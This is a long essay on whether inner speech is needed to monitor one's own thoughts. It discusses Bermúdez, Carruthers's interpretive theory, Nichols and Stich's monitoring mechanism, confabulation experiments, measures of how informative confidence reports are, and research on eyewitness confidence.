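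Evidence about reasoning gives less support to the view that language is necessary. In a 1981 experiment by Jonathan Evans and P. G. Brooks, which Bernués and Jorba use against Bermúdez, people judged whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument was roughly this: if it isn't a triangle, it isn't red; it isn't red; so it isn't a triangle. (The conclusion does not follow, because a triangle might be blue.) Participants who had to repeat a counting sequence as they worked were no less accurate than those who didn't, and they answered faster. Fernyhough reports a similar pattern across experiments on reasoning with statements, where verbal interference generally disrupts reasoning no more than tapping out a spatial pattern does. Verbal memory does seem to help people remember premises presented one after another.

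Bernués and Jorba regard the experiment as conclusive. But Bermúdez does not require the sentences to be silent, and the experimenters supplied every argument in sentences, which participants may have examined without rehearsing. Participants were also judging arguments about coloured shapes that they had no reason to believe. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that people probably do not have to repeat an argument to themselves to assess it. It also measured whether people judged the arguments correctly, not how well they could tell when they had made a mistake.

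Suppression can also interfere with correcting an error after feedback. In a card-sorting test, people must work out the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* describes an experiment by Dunbar and Sussman in which suppression made healthy people keep using the old rule more often at the first change. Listening for tones did not. The suggested explanation is that people lost track of the rules. If so, inner speech was helping them remember what to do, and they may still have known that they were getting it wrong.

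A better test would combine suppression with confidence ratings to see whether people's sensitivity falls while their accuracy stays the same. Langland-Hassan and colleagues proposed an experiment like this with healthy adults. If the trouble with abstract categories came from missing words and not from the stroke, suppression should produce it too.

### Children who rate their own certainty

Young children are useful in this debate because they may be able to talk aloud before they can talk silently to themselves. Bernués and Jorba rely on two 2024 studies that asked children directly about their confidence.

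In the study by Langenhoff and colleagues, children aged four to six learned a made-up category, "blicket", pointed out the toys that belonged to it, and then rated how sure they were. When someone introduced as an expert chose different toys, the children became less confident and looked for more information. Disagreement from a non-expert did not lower their confidence. The children therefore seem to have considered who was disagreeing with them, which is a reason to think they were evaluating evidence and not just feeling uneasy.

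Gardier and Geurten studied children aged two and a half to four and a half. After each choice in a memory test, a child pointed to a picture of a confident character or a doubtful one. The experimenters also told the children that they could ask for a clue, but only when they felt they needed one. Bernués and Jorba argue that these explicit questions made the children think consciously about their own thinking.

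Whether this is evidence against Bermúdez depends on when inner speech begins. Bernués and Jorba say it begins at six or seven. If that is right, almost none of these children could have been using it. Part of the evidence for this age is that children under about seven do not show the pattern of memory errors that adults show when they silently rehearse words. But rehearsing a list is a deliberate memory strategy, and a child who has not discovered it might still be able to think "that one's a blicket" in words. The memory evidence therefore shows when children start using inner speech for one purpose, and they may have it earlier.

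A child without inner speech can still talk to herself aloud, as Vygotsky's theory expects at this age. Bernués and Jorba accept that the two studies do not rule out that the children did this. They argue, however, that ordinary chatter would not be enough, and that Bermúdez's view requires the children to have said aloud the exact thought they were assessing.

However, the children need not have put the belief into words themselves if someone else did. Langenhoff's experimenters asked questions such as "How sure are you that these toys are blickets?", which contain the belief the child is supposed to assess. Bermúdez allows a spoken sentence to carry the thought, so he can say that the experimenter provided the sentence. Gardier and Geurten's pictures involve less wording, but a child could choose the doubtful character because she feels unsure, without considering any particular belief.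 The strongest evidence for second-order thought therefore comes from Langenhoff's experiment, where the experimenters also gave the children the words for that thought.

Both studies measured metacognition, and their results make it implausible that judging one's confidence depends on a fully developed inner voice. The studies cannot test the acquisition claim because all the children had already learned a good deal of language.

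### Learning what doubt means

Heyes and colleagues think that people learn from one another how to interpret their own signals of doubt. For example, a parent who says "you're not sure, are you? Have another look" gives a child a word for their hesitation and a way to respond to it. Other cultures could teach children to interpret and respond to the same hesitation differently.

The theory predicts that children who hear more talk about thoughts should become better at interpreting their own. So far, the evidence is mainly about how children understand other people's minds. In 2002, Ted Ruffman and colleagues found that children whose mothers talked more about mental states later did better on tests of understanding other minds, even after accounting for the children's earlier scores. Such talk may well help, but mothers who talk more about thoughts probably differ from other mothers in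 other ways too, and the study did not test whether the children knew when they were wrong.

Deaf people who grow up without a usable language provide a stronger test. According to Lupyan et al., deaf children who do not encounter a conventional sign language have difficulty understanding other minds. Adults who rely on gestures they invented also have trouble representing exact numbers, even in a society that counts and uses money. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported on deaf adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language had emerged within a few decades. The oldest signers had few signs for mental states and did worse than younger signers on tests of false belief. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better on the tests.

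Lupyan et al. explain such effects by saying that a vocabulary stores distinctions earlier speakers worked out. Almost everyone can learn number words, though hardly anyone would invent them alone. Words such as "guess", "remember" and "suppose" might likewise teach a child to distinguish mental states that she would otherwise treat as the same. The article also cites AI models trained to predict text, which have learned to do many things besides producing grammatical sentences. This shows how much a learner can extract from language, but people may still be able to learn the same distinctions in some other way.

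Adults with aphasia after a stroke can still think about beliefs, while deaf people who never had much language find it difficult. Lupyan et al. conclude that language may be needed to develop an understanding of minds. That would support the acquisition claim and count against the vehicle claim, since people would need language to develop the ability but not to use it later. The comparison is imperfect because a child without language also misses much of her schooling and many ordinary friendships. These losses do not as easily explain why the Nicaraguan adults improved long after childhood, though they may have gained new company along with the new signs.

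The decisive experiment for Ana's kind of thought would test deaf adults who are just beginning to learn a sign language. They would bet on their own answers in a task like Langland-Hassan's, and repeat it as they learned the language. Heyes and colleagues could accept that these adults would bet sensibly from the start, as monkeys do. But their theory predicts that the learners would get better at working out what a feeling of doubt was about, for instance at recognising that an answer had come easily only because they had just seen it somewhere else.

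## Do people observe their own thoughts or interpret themselves?

Varley and Siegal studied a man with severe aphasia who could work out what somebody else falsely believed. This is also evidence that he could recognise his own mistaken beliefs, but only if people use the same ability to understand themselves and others. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks they do, while Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, also philosophers, think people have a separate mechanism for detecting their own beliefs.

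### Reading one's own mind from evidence

When Ana's friend frowns at her answer, she concludes that he disagrees. She cannot observe his belief, so she infers it from his face, his words and what she knows about him. Psychologists call this ability mindreading. Carruthers (2011), in *The Opacity of Mind*, argues that people also use it to learn about their own beliefs, judgements and decisions.

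According to his "interpretive sensory-access" theory, the mindreading faculty receives only sensory information. It has access to what Ana sees and hears, including her own behaviour, and to her mental images, feelings and inner speech, but not directly to her belief that Austen wrote *Middlemarch*. It interprets this evidence to produce the thought "I believe it was Austen", so quickly that Ana doesn't notice the interpretation. Alex Byrne, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Carruthers calls access to a mental state "transparent" when it involves no interpretation. On this theory, Ana has transparent access to the sound of her inner speech but not to the belief behind it.

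Ana will usually be right about herself, because she has far more evidence about her own thoughts than anyone else does. For example, only she can hear her inner speech. Carruthers thinks self-knowledge seems direct because people evolved to assume that they know their own thoughts without interpretation. On his account, this assumption makes it simpler to attribute thoughts and rarely leads to mistakes. If he is right, the impression that self-knowledge is direct is not evidence against his theory.

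Inner speech is an important part of Ana's evidence, but she has to interpret it. If she silently says "It was Austen", she may be stating a belief, guessing, or repeating what somebody else said. Bermúdez relied on Carruthers's observation that people hardly ever wonder what their inner words mean, but Ana could know what the sentence means and still have to work out whether she believes it.

Carruthers also argues that an inner sentence is not a decision. Suppose Ana says to herself "I'll look it up tonight". A decision would settle what she will do. The sentence has that effect only if she takes herself to have made a commitment and wants to keep it, so the real decision depends on further, unconscious reasoning. Critics can reply that this definition of a decision is too strict. If saying the sentence reliably leads Ana to look up the answer, it is natural to say she decided when she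 said it.

Bermúdez thinks Ana needs a sentence because it displays the structure of the thought she is assessing. For Carruthers, the sentence is a piece of evidence, like her friend's frown, and other evidence can replace it. Ana might infer that she believes it was Austen from picturing the name on the cover, or from walking to the wrong shelf in the library. Her conclusion is a thought about a thought, but the theory doesn't require it to be in English. The theory therefore supports the aid claim but not the vehicle claim for natural language.

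It also suggests that losing inner speech should most impair people's ability to monitor thoughts that are hard to picture. Ana can picture a garden or a triangle, but the thought that a conclusion does not follow from its premises is hard to picture. Without words, such a thought might leave little sensory evidence. This fits the finding by Langland-Hassan and colleagues that people with aphasia had trouble judging their own answers only when the categories were abstract.

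Carruthers's theory would face a problem if someone knew she was having a definite thought that came with no sensory sign. Some of Hurlburt's participants reported "unsymbolised" thoughts, which may be examples. *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (Rimkevičius, 2020) sets out Carruthers's reply. The beep that prompted each report may have masked a fleeting image or word, or participants may have forgotten it, and some later withdrew their reports. These doubts about the method are reasonable, but they could be raised about any report of wordless thinking. The reports would be stronger evidence against the theory if people kept making them when sensory cues were easy to notice.

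### A mechanism for detecting beliefs

Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose a much simpler "Monitoring Mechanism". If Ana has a mental representation with the content that Austen wrote *Middlemarch*, the mechanism copies it, adds the equivalent of "I believe that", and stores the result as a new belief. It needs no information about what Ana has said, done or pictured.

The mechanism only detects mental states. To explain why she believes something, or to predict what she will do about it, Ana uses the same knowledge about minds that she uses for other people. Nichols and Stich can therefore accept that people often misunderstand their own motives.

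Copying a thought and embedding it in a larger one requires a code in which thoughts have parts, but that code could be mentalese. Their theory, like Carruthers's, therefore does not require second-order thoughts to be in a natural language. It also doesn't explain part of Ana's case, because adding "I believe that" to a belief gives her no information about how likely the belief is to be true. To think "I may be wrong", she needs information about the strength of the belief or how she arrived at it.

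The two theories make different predictions about brain damage and developmental disorders. If Nichols and Stich are right, a disorder could leave someone unable to detect her own beliefs but still good at understanding other people, or the reverse. Carruthers expects damage to the mindreading faculty to affect both abilities. On his theory, someone could lose self-knowledge alone only if the damage cut off her evidence about herself, as deafness would cut off some of her evidence about others.

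### Mistaken explanations of one's own behaviour

People sometimes sincerely give false accounts of their own mental states or reasons, which psychologists call confabulation. Carruthers considers confabulation some of the best evidence for his theory, because people who interpret themselves should make mistakes when the evidence they rely on is misleading.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers inspected four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. They attributed their choices to the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

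In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named the first product that came to mind in a given category, such as detergent. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made them more likely to name Tide. Across several such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, they rarely mentioned the words they had learned, and said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

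Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to outsiders and asked them what would influence people's responses. The outsiders tended to give the same explanations as the participants, including the mistaken ones. This is a good reason to think that the participants were applying common-sense psychology to themselves rather than observing the causes of their behaviour.

Split-brain patients sometimes explain an action even though the half of the brain that is speaking did not see what prompted it. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech, and it receives what the patient sees on the right. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux briefly showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, so the speaking half of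 his brain saw the claw but not the snow. When he then chose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half of the brain controls, pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found something similar in healthy people, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rose to no more than 26% when the researchers included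 people who said afterwards that they had suspected something.

Those who missed a swap usually explained the choice without difficulty, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. These explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. The researchers call this choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) found a similar result with 180 supermarket shoppers who tasted jam or smelled tea. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

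### Causes, past choices and current thoughts

Most of these mistakes concern why people did something, and someone can be wrong about that and still know what she now thinks. A shopper may have been right that the stockings on the right seemed better made to her, and that this was why she preferred them. But she didn't realize that their position had affected her impression. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a good deal about their current sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans. Nichols and Stich can explain the results by saying that the Monitoring Mechanism detected the shopper's preference correctly and that she then guessed at its cause.

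The choice-blindness experiments also involve memory. When a participant explained why he liked the woman with earrings, he was looking at her photograph and had presumably forgotten some details of the other one. He was wrong about which face he had chosen a few seconds before, but he may have found the woman in the photograph he was holding attractive.

A later experiment comes closer to testing current attitudes. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people rate their agreement with moral statements, for example about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email. A hidden sticker then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. When participants read the statements aloud and discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said they believed.

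Carruthers can easily explain this by saying that the participants saw a statement with their own mark beside it, took the mark as evidence of what they believed, and defended the statement. But some of them may never have had a firm opinion, and others may have changed their minds when they read the new wording. In that case, they described their current attitudes correctly. The same problem affects older experiments in which students agree to write an essay against their own opinion and afterwards report an opinion closer to the essay's. Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that the students were working out their opinions from their behaviour, but writing the essay may have changed what they thought.

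The most relevant case in Carruthers (2009), *How we know our own minds*, is a split-brain patient whose right hemisphere saw the instruction "Walk!". He got up and, when asked what he was doing, said he was going to get a Coke. This was a false report of a *current* intention, and he apparently made it as easily as anyone else would. Nichols and Stich could say that his Monitoring Mechanism could not reach the other half of his brain, so he had to guess. However, he did not notice that he was guessing. The case therefore shows that someone can interpret himself and think he simply knows what he intends, but it does not show that people with intact brains always do this.

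Carruthers also cites experiments in which people seemed to be wrong about their own decisions. Rimkevičius thinks the two experiments Carruthers relied on most were too flawed to support his conclusions, but that later studies support part of them. In one of these later studies, Jay Olson and colleagues used a magic trick to convince people that a brain scanner could put a number into their heads. The participants had chosen the number themselves, but they reported less control over the choice than when the scanner was supposedly only reading it. This is a mistake about a decision, though the researchers had given the participants a plausible but false reason to make it.

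Other critics accept the mistakes but explain them differently. Georges Rey suggests that people make up reasons because the experimenter seems to expect an answer. Carruthers replies that experimenters usually try hard to remove this pressure. Sophie Keeling argues that people feel obliged to know the reasons for their own attitudes and so produce some. Rimkevičius answers that someone who feels this obligation could still be interpreting herself, and that people also make mistakes about mere causes, which they don't feel obliged to give as reasons.

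The evidence that people interpret themselves is therefore strong for the causes of their behaviour and considerably weaker for their current beliefs. Ana's thought that she may be wrong about *Middlemarch* is about a current belief, so Carruthers cannot establish from the confabulation experiments alone that she reaches this thought by interpretation.

### Can interpretation produce accurate confidence?

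People are often more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, even when they answer similar questions one after another. This may seem to require direct access, since Ana's general opinion of how well she knows novels would not tell her which answers to doubt.

Carruthers answers that the evidence can change from one trial to the next. On his view, people judge whether they know something from cues such as how easily it comes to mind, as Koriat proposed. Suppose Ana answers 100 questions. Sixty answers come quickly, and 51 of these (85%) are right and 9 are wrong. The other 40 come slowly, and 18 of these (45%) are right and 22 are wrong. If she says "I'm not sure" whenever an answer comes slowly, she will express doubt about 22 of her 31 errors (71%) but only 18 of her 69 correct answers (26%). Her confidence would then have considerable sensitivity to whether she is right,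 even though she used a single cue and never inspected a belief.

Accurate confidence is therefore compatible with his theory. He predicts that monitoring will not be very reliable unless people train hard at it, because cues like speed are imperfect. But "not very reliable" is too vague to test by itself, and a theory of direct access could also allow for errors if the mechanism were noisy.

Carruthers treats bets and similar behaviour separately from what people say about their confidence. A person who skips a difficult trial may simply expect to fail, as he says of monkeys. She needs to turn her mindreading faculty on herself only if she forms the thought that she is unsure. He therefore needs two explanations of confidence, an expectation about the world when a person bets and an interpretation of her own state when she says how sure she is.

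Some cues are hard to explain if mindreading receives only sensory information. Fleming's experiment with magnetic pulses suggested that preparing a movement affects confidence, but this preparation is not obviously a sensation. Carruthers can reply that it affects confidence indirectly, through a feeling of ease or hesitation. Rimkevičius notes that Carruthers already allows people to recognise directly whether a feeling is positive or negative. But if any internal signal can count as evidence once it has produced some feeling, his theory becomes harder to distinguish from the view that people monitor their own decisions directly.

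Carruthers suggests that interpretation can make people more reliable about themselves than about others, because they have additional sensory information in their own case. Allen and May, in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?*, conclude that it is not clear his theory can preserve this advantage. More evidence usually helps, but some of it may be misleading. For example, if Ana silently reassures herself that she is certain, she may take the sentence as evidence of certainty, while a friend who sees only her hesitation correctly judges that she is unsure.

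### Testing whether the two abilities come apart

Experiments with children provide one test of whether people understand themselves and others with the same faculty. In one, a child sees a sweet packet, says it contains sweets, and then finds pencils inside. Many three-year-olds then say that they had thought all along that it contained pencils, and that a friend who has not looked inside will think so too. A 2001 review of many such studies by Henry Wellman and colleagues found that children learn to answer correctly about both themselves and others at about four.

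This supports Carruthers, although the question about the child's own belief concerns the past and so depends on memory. Nichols and Stich point to other experiments in which young children were better at saying what they knew than what someone else knew. Carruthers replies that the question about the other person was harder, because a child could remember looking into a box but had to infer whether the other person had looked.

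The evidence from disorders is more complicated. Some people with schizophrenia say that somebody else controls their movements or puts thoughts into their heads. Nichols and Stich think that some of these people still understand others well. Carruthers attributes the symptoms to a lower-level fault. When someone moves, her brain normally compares the sensations it predicted with those that arrive. If this comparison fails, her own movement may feel foreign, leading her to conclude wrongly that somebody else controls it, even though her mindreading faculty is intact.

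This explanation is plausible, but it shows how difficult the theory is to refute, because Carruthers can look for a fault in the evidence whenever somebody loses only self-knowledge. In *Guilt by dissociation*, Robbins (2009) considers it premature to conclude from the developmental and clinical evidence that neither ability ever occurs without the other.

*Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (Peters, 2014) describes a patient whose hands both made inappropriate movements. The patient denied intending the left hand's movements but claimed to have intended the right hand's. If a single faculty interprets both hands, it is unclear why it would treat them differently. Rimkevičius calls this a difficult case but thinks that a damaged Monitoring Mechanism would not explain it any better. The patient may also have had different sensory evidence from each hand, and one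 patient is not enough reason to reject either theory.

Researchers have tested this question most systematically with autistic people, because many of them find it hard to work out what others think. Nichols and Stich argue that autistic people can still report their own thoughts. In 1994, for example, Hurlburt, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith found that three autistic adults could describe what they were experiencing at random moments, which was mostly visual images. But Carruthers accepts that people have direct access to their mental images, so these reports do not show that the adults could detect their beliefs directly.

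Carruthers and several colleagues then compared people's confidence judgements with their mindreading. Rimkevičius reports that autistic and non-autistic people who were better at mindreading were also better at explicit metacognition, in which they judged their own certainty. Mindreading was not related to performance on implicit tasks like those used with animals, and autistic people did those tasks as well as non-autistic people. This fits Carruthers's claim that the implicit tasks measure expectations about the world. However, mindreading and explicit metacognition could also be correlated because the tests of both draw on language or general reasoning.

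A 2021 experiment by Toby Nicholson, Carruthers and others addresses part of this problem. Adults without autism judged their own confidence while doing a second task that required mindreading. Their explicit confidence judgements became less accurate, but their performance on the implicit task did not decline. Comparisons with second tasks that required no mindreading helped rule out the possibility that any distraction would have had the same effect.

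If explicit confidence judgements use mindreading, the evidence from deaf signers in Nicaragua becomes more relevant to self-monitoring. Learning signs for mental states seems to have helped them understand other people's false beliefs, and Carruthers's theory implies that it should also have helped them recognise their own. But the 2021 experiment shows only that confidence judgements and mindreading compete for some resource. Nichols and Stich could say that both need the concept of belief, or the ability to embed one thought in another, even if a separate mechanism supplies the information about oneself.

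## When does a report of uncertainty or error carry information?

Ana's friend is deciding whether to look up who wrote *Middlemarch*. Whether she detects her doubt directly or infers it, her "I may be wrong" helps him only if she says it more often when she is wrong than when she is right. In general, a report carries information about an answer when the two are statistically dependent, meaning that the answer's chance of being right varies with the report.

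An honest and accurate report can fail this test. Someone who feels unsure about every answer and always says so describes her state of mind correctly, but her listener can't tell which answers to check. Informative reports can also be inaccurate, as the next example shows.

### Two speakers

Ben and Clara each answer 100 quiz questions and get 70 right. Ben says he is 70% sure of every answer. Clara says she is 99% sure of 60 of her answers, and 57 of those are right. She says she is 90% sure of the other 40, but only 13 of those are right.

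Ben is perfectly calibrated, while Clara is very overconfident, since her stated confidence averages 95%. But a friend who has time to check 40 answers will find 27 of Clara's 30 errors if he checks the ones she called 90%, and only about 12 errors if he checks any 40 of Ben's.

Information theory provides a measure of this difference. If an answer has a probability p of being right, a listener's uncertainty about it, in bits, is

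H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The listener's uncertainty is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the listener is certain. Before Ben or Clara says anything about an answer, p is 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.88 bits. Ben's "70%" leaves p unchanged, so his reports carry no information. Clara's "99%" raises p to 57/60, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.29 bits. Her "90%" lowers p to 13/40, which increases the uncertainty slightly, to 0.91 bits. The average uncertainty after she speaks is 0.6 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.54 bits, so her reports carry about 0.35 bits per answer.

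A listener can use this information only if he knows how often Clara is right when she says "90%". Someone who takes the figure literally will accept 27 wrong answers, while someone who has checked her past answers will take it to mean "probably wrong".

### What the common measures miss

Researchers rarely report bits. They use several other measures, most of which capture either sensitivity or calibration but not both.

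| Measure | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 70% | 70% |
| Information per answer | 0 bits | 0.35 bits |
| Area under the type 2 curve | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |

The type 2 curve shows how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. "Type 2" means that the person is judging their own answer, not the stimulus. To draw the curve, a researcher picks a level of confidence, calculates the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers above it, and repeats this for other levels. If the level is set between 90% and 99%, 81% of Clara's right answers and 10% of her wrong ones fall above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

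This area depends on the order of the ratings, not their values, so it would be the same if Clara had said "20%" and "10%". It also depends on how hard the task is. The single-signal system from the section on wordless signals bases its confidence on the same evidence as its choice and uses that evidence perfectly. Its calculated area would be about 0.67 on a task where it is right 70% of the time and 0.80 where it is right 84% of the time, although it monitors itself equally well on both.

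Fleming and Lau discuss a measure called meta-d′ that corrects for this. The standard measure d′ is how well someone can tell two kinds of stimulus apart, in units of the noise in her evidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which a single-signal system's confidence would separate right from wrong answers as well as hers does. If the two are equal, she uses all the evidence behind her choices when she rates them. If meta-d′ is higher, she apparently has further evidence, such as the second signal in Fleming and Daw's model. But meta-d′ usually requires a task with two possible answers and assumes a particular shape for the noise, so it doesn't suit open questions such as who wrote *Middlemarch*. Like the type 2 curve, it also doesn't measure calibration.

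Expected calibration error measures only calibration. A researcher groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Clara's gaps are 4 points on 60 answers and 57.5 points on 40, so her error is 0.25. Ben's perfect score shows that the measure ignores sensitivity. The result can also depend on the grouping, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one group may cancel out.

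The number of bits does not measure whether a speaker is more confident when she is right or when she is wrong. If she were regularly more confident when wrong, her reports would carry plenty of information but mislead anyone who did not know to reverse them.

The choice of measure has affected American courts. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how researchers long correlated witnesses' confidence with their accuracy and found weak to moderate correlations. Several state courts concluded that juries should give confidence little weight or none. In one experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.36, yet witnesses who picked someone out were right 27% of the time when they were 0–20% confident and 85% of the time when they were 90–100% confident. A correlation can be low even when calibration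 is perfect, because it also depends on how many people use each level of confidence. The success rate at each level is more useful to jurors, who know how confident a witness was and want to know how likely the witness is to be right.

### Four conditions

Ana's report of doubt will be a useful guide to her errors to the extent that four conditions hold:

1. Some signal in her varies with whether she is right.
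2. That signal affects what she says.
3. The listener can interpret her scale.
4. Nothing else has a stronger effect on her words.

The signal condition fails when the cause of an error also makes the wrong answer feel right, as with a common misconception. Even an honest report will then express confidence.

An internal error signal can also fail to produce a verbal report, as when a typist slows down after an error but can't report it. An experimenter would learn more from timing her keystrokes than from asking her how the typing went.

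In principle, Clara's "90%" carries the same information to everyone, but a stranger doesn't know how she uses the scale, so can't extract it. The problem is worse with phrases like "fairly sure", which different people may use for very different degrees of confidence.

Manners, money or fear can change how much confidence people report. In *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, Shea and Frith (2019) argue that thoughts available for conscious reasoning always come with some indication of how reliable they are, usually a degree of confidence. In their model, however, norms and incentives modify confidence before a person reports it. A consultant whose clients pay for certainty may therefore be very good at sensing when she is guessing and never say so. Her reports would still carry information if the incentive raised them all by the same amount, because a listener could correct for that.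 But if it makes her report certainty every time, a listener cannot use her reports to tell which answers are guesses.

A report can carry information without meeting the second condition. Suppose Ana tells a friend "I'm not sure" after every answer about a Victorian novel because she believes she is bad at the subject. If she is right, her friend learns something about her answers, even though no signal from the present attempt affected what she said. He could have learned as much from her past scores. To find out whether her self-monitoring adds any information, he needs to compare her reports with what he could predict without them.

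### Does the speaker know more than an observer?

Comparing a speaker with an observer can test for privileged access. The observer gets the same evidence as the speaker, and both predict which of her answers are wrong. If her predictions are more accurate, she has some source of information about herself that he lacks. A stricter test is whether her reports improve his predictions once he has used everything else he knows.

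Clara might fail the stricter version. Suppose all 60 answers she called 99% were about geography and all 40 she called 90% were about opera. An observer who knew she was weak on opera could sort her answers the same way. Her reports would still give a stranger 0.35 bits per answer, but they would add nothing to what this observer knew.

The observer must not know the correct answers, or he could spot every error without knowing anything about Clara's mind. What else counts as "the same evidence" is less clear. If he gets only the questions and her answers, Clara may do better because she noticed how slowly a name came to her. This would show that she has private information, which Carruthers and Proust both accept, but not that she has direct access to her belief, because she might be interpreting the slowness. To challenge Carruthers, experimenters would also have to give the observer the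 cues that Carruthers thinks people use, such as response times and whatever other names came to mind, and show that Clara still did better. Her feelings and inner speech would be difficult to give him, so a complete test may be impossible.

Lindsay, Nilsen and Read (2000), in *Witnessing-condition Heterogeneity and Witnesses' Versus Investigators' Confidence*, ran something close to the simpler version. In each of 144 pairs of students, one played a witness and saw a person on video under good or poor viewing conditions. The other played an investigator, who interviewed the witness, showed her a set of photographs and judged whether her decision was correct. Investigators could distinguish accurate from inaccurate witnesses to some extent, but the witnesses' own confidence was a better guide to accuracy, and adding the investigators' ratings did not improve on it.

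The witnesses had useful information that they did not fully convey in the interview. But unlike the investigators, they had seen the video, so part of their advantage may have been knowing how good their view was. A witness who thinks "it was dark, so I could easily be wrong" is reasoning about the lighting, and an investigator who had seen the video could have reasoned the same way.

### Eyewitnesses before and after feedback

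Research on police lineups shows that the same person's report can be informative one day and almost worthless later. In a modern photo lineup, a witness sees one suspect among several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. In experiments, participants watch a staged crime and then see a lineup that may or may not include the culprit.

Wixted and Wells reanalysed eyewitness lineup experiments, using only fair lineups and confidence ratings that witnesses gave within minutes of choosing. They measured how often an identified suspect was guilty, leaving out picks of fillers because police already know those are wrong. Across 15 experiments, 63.7% of suspects identified with 0–20% confidence were guilty, compared with 97.1% of those identified with 90–100% confidence. About half the lineups contained the culprit, so about 50% of suspects picked at random would have been guilty.

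Accuracy is harder to measure in real cases, because nobody knows for certain who is guilty, but researchers can estimate it from how often witnesses pick fillers, who are known to be innocent. In a study with the Houston police, very confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. There were five fillers for every suspect, so if these witnesses picked innocent suspects as often as the average filler, about three of the 72 suspects were innocent, which suggests that about 96% of the confident identifications of suspects were correct. The estimate depends on the lineups being fair, which the researchers checked in a random sample of 30.

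*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) describes the effect of telling a witness that she identified the right person. In the original experiments, which Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published in 1998, the lineup never contained the culprit, so everyone who chose someone was mistaken. The experimenter told some participants "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was somebody else, and told the rest nothing. All of them then reported how confident they had been *when they made the choice*. Those told they were right remembered being more confident. They also remembered having a better view and paying closer attention, neither of which the feedback could have changed.

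Being told they were right makes mistaken witnesses much more confident. *The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later* (2014) combined results from about 7,000 participants. According to Smalarz's summary in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (2015), only 6% of mistaken witnesses who received no feedback reported confidence of 80% or more, compared with 29% of those told they were right. Feedback affects accurate witnesses less. As an invented example, it might raise the share of accurate witnesses who report such high confidence from 40% to 50%. Accurate witnesses would then be nearly seven times as likely as mistaken ones to report high confidence without feedback, but less than twice as likely with it.

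Listeners may not notice when feedback has inflated a witness's report. Smalarz and Wells showed people videos of witnesses testifying and asked them to judge whether each witness had identified the right person. Viewers believed 70% of the accurate witnesses and 36% of the mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but about 63% of both groups when the witnesses had been told they were right. In Smalarz's later experiment, however, feedback did not impair viewers' ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. It is well established that feedback inflates witnesses' reports, but less certain how much this reduces what a jury can learn from the testimony as a whole.

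Jennifer Thompson's case shows how serious the consequences can be. She looked at police photographs for nearly five minutes before picking out Ronald Cotton and saying "I think this is the guy". Her hesitation was an accurate warning, but she became increasingly sure after the police encouraged her, and a jury convicted Cotton in 1985, largely on her testimony. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson no longer remembered hesitating and recalled that she had been completely confident when she first saw his photograph.

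Her sincerity did not make her report reliable, because feedback changes what witnesses believe about their past confidence. In the 1998 experiments, most participants denied that feedback had affected their answers, but they were as affected as those who admitted it. Wixted and Wells therefore recommend that the officer who runs the lineup should not know which person is the suspect, and should record the witness's confidence immediately. Real witnesses can apparently provide useful reports at that stage. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* reports on 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom. Their answers to several questions, given before they knew whether they had picked the suspect, reliably distinguished those who had from those who had picked a filler.

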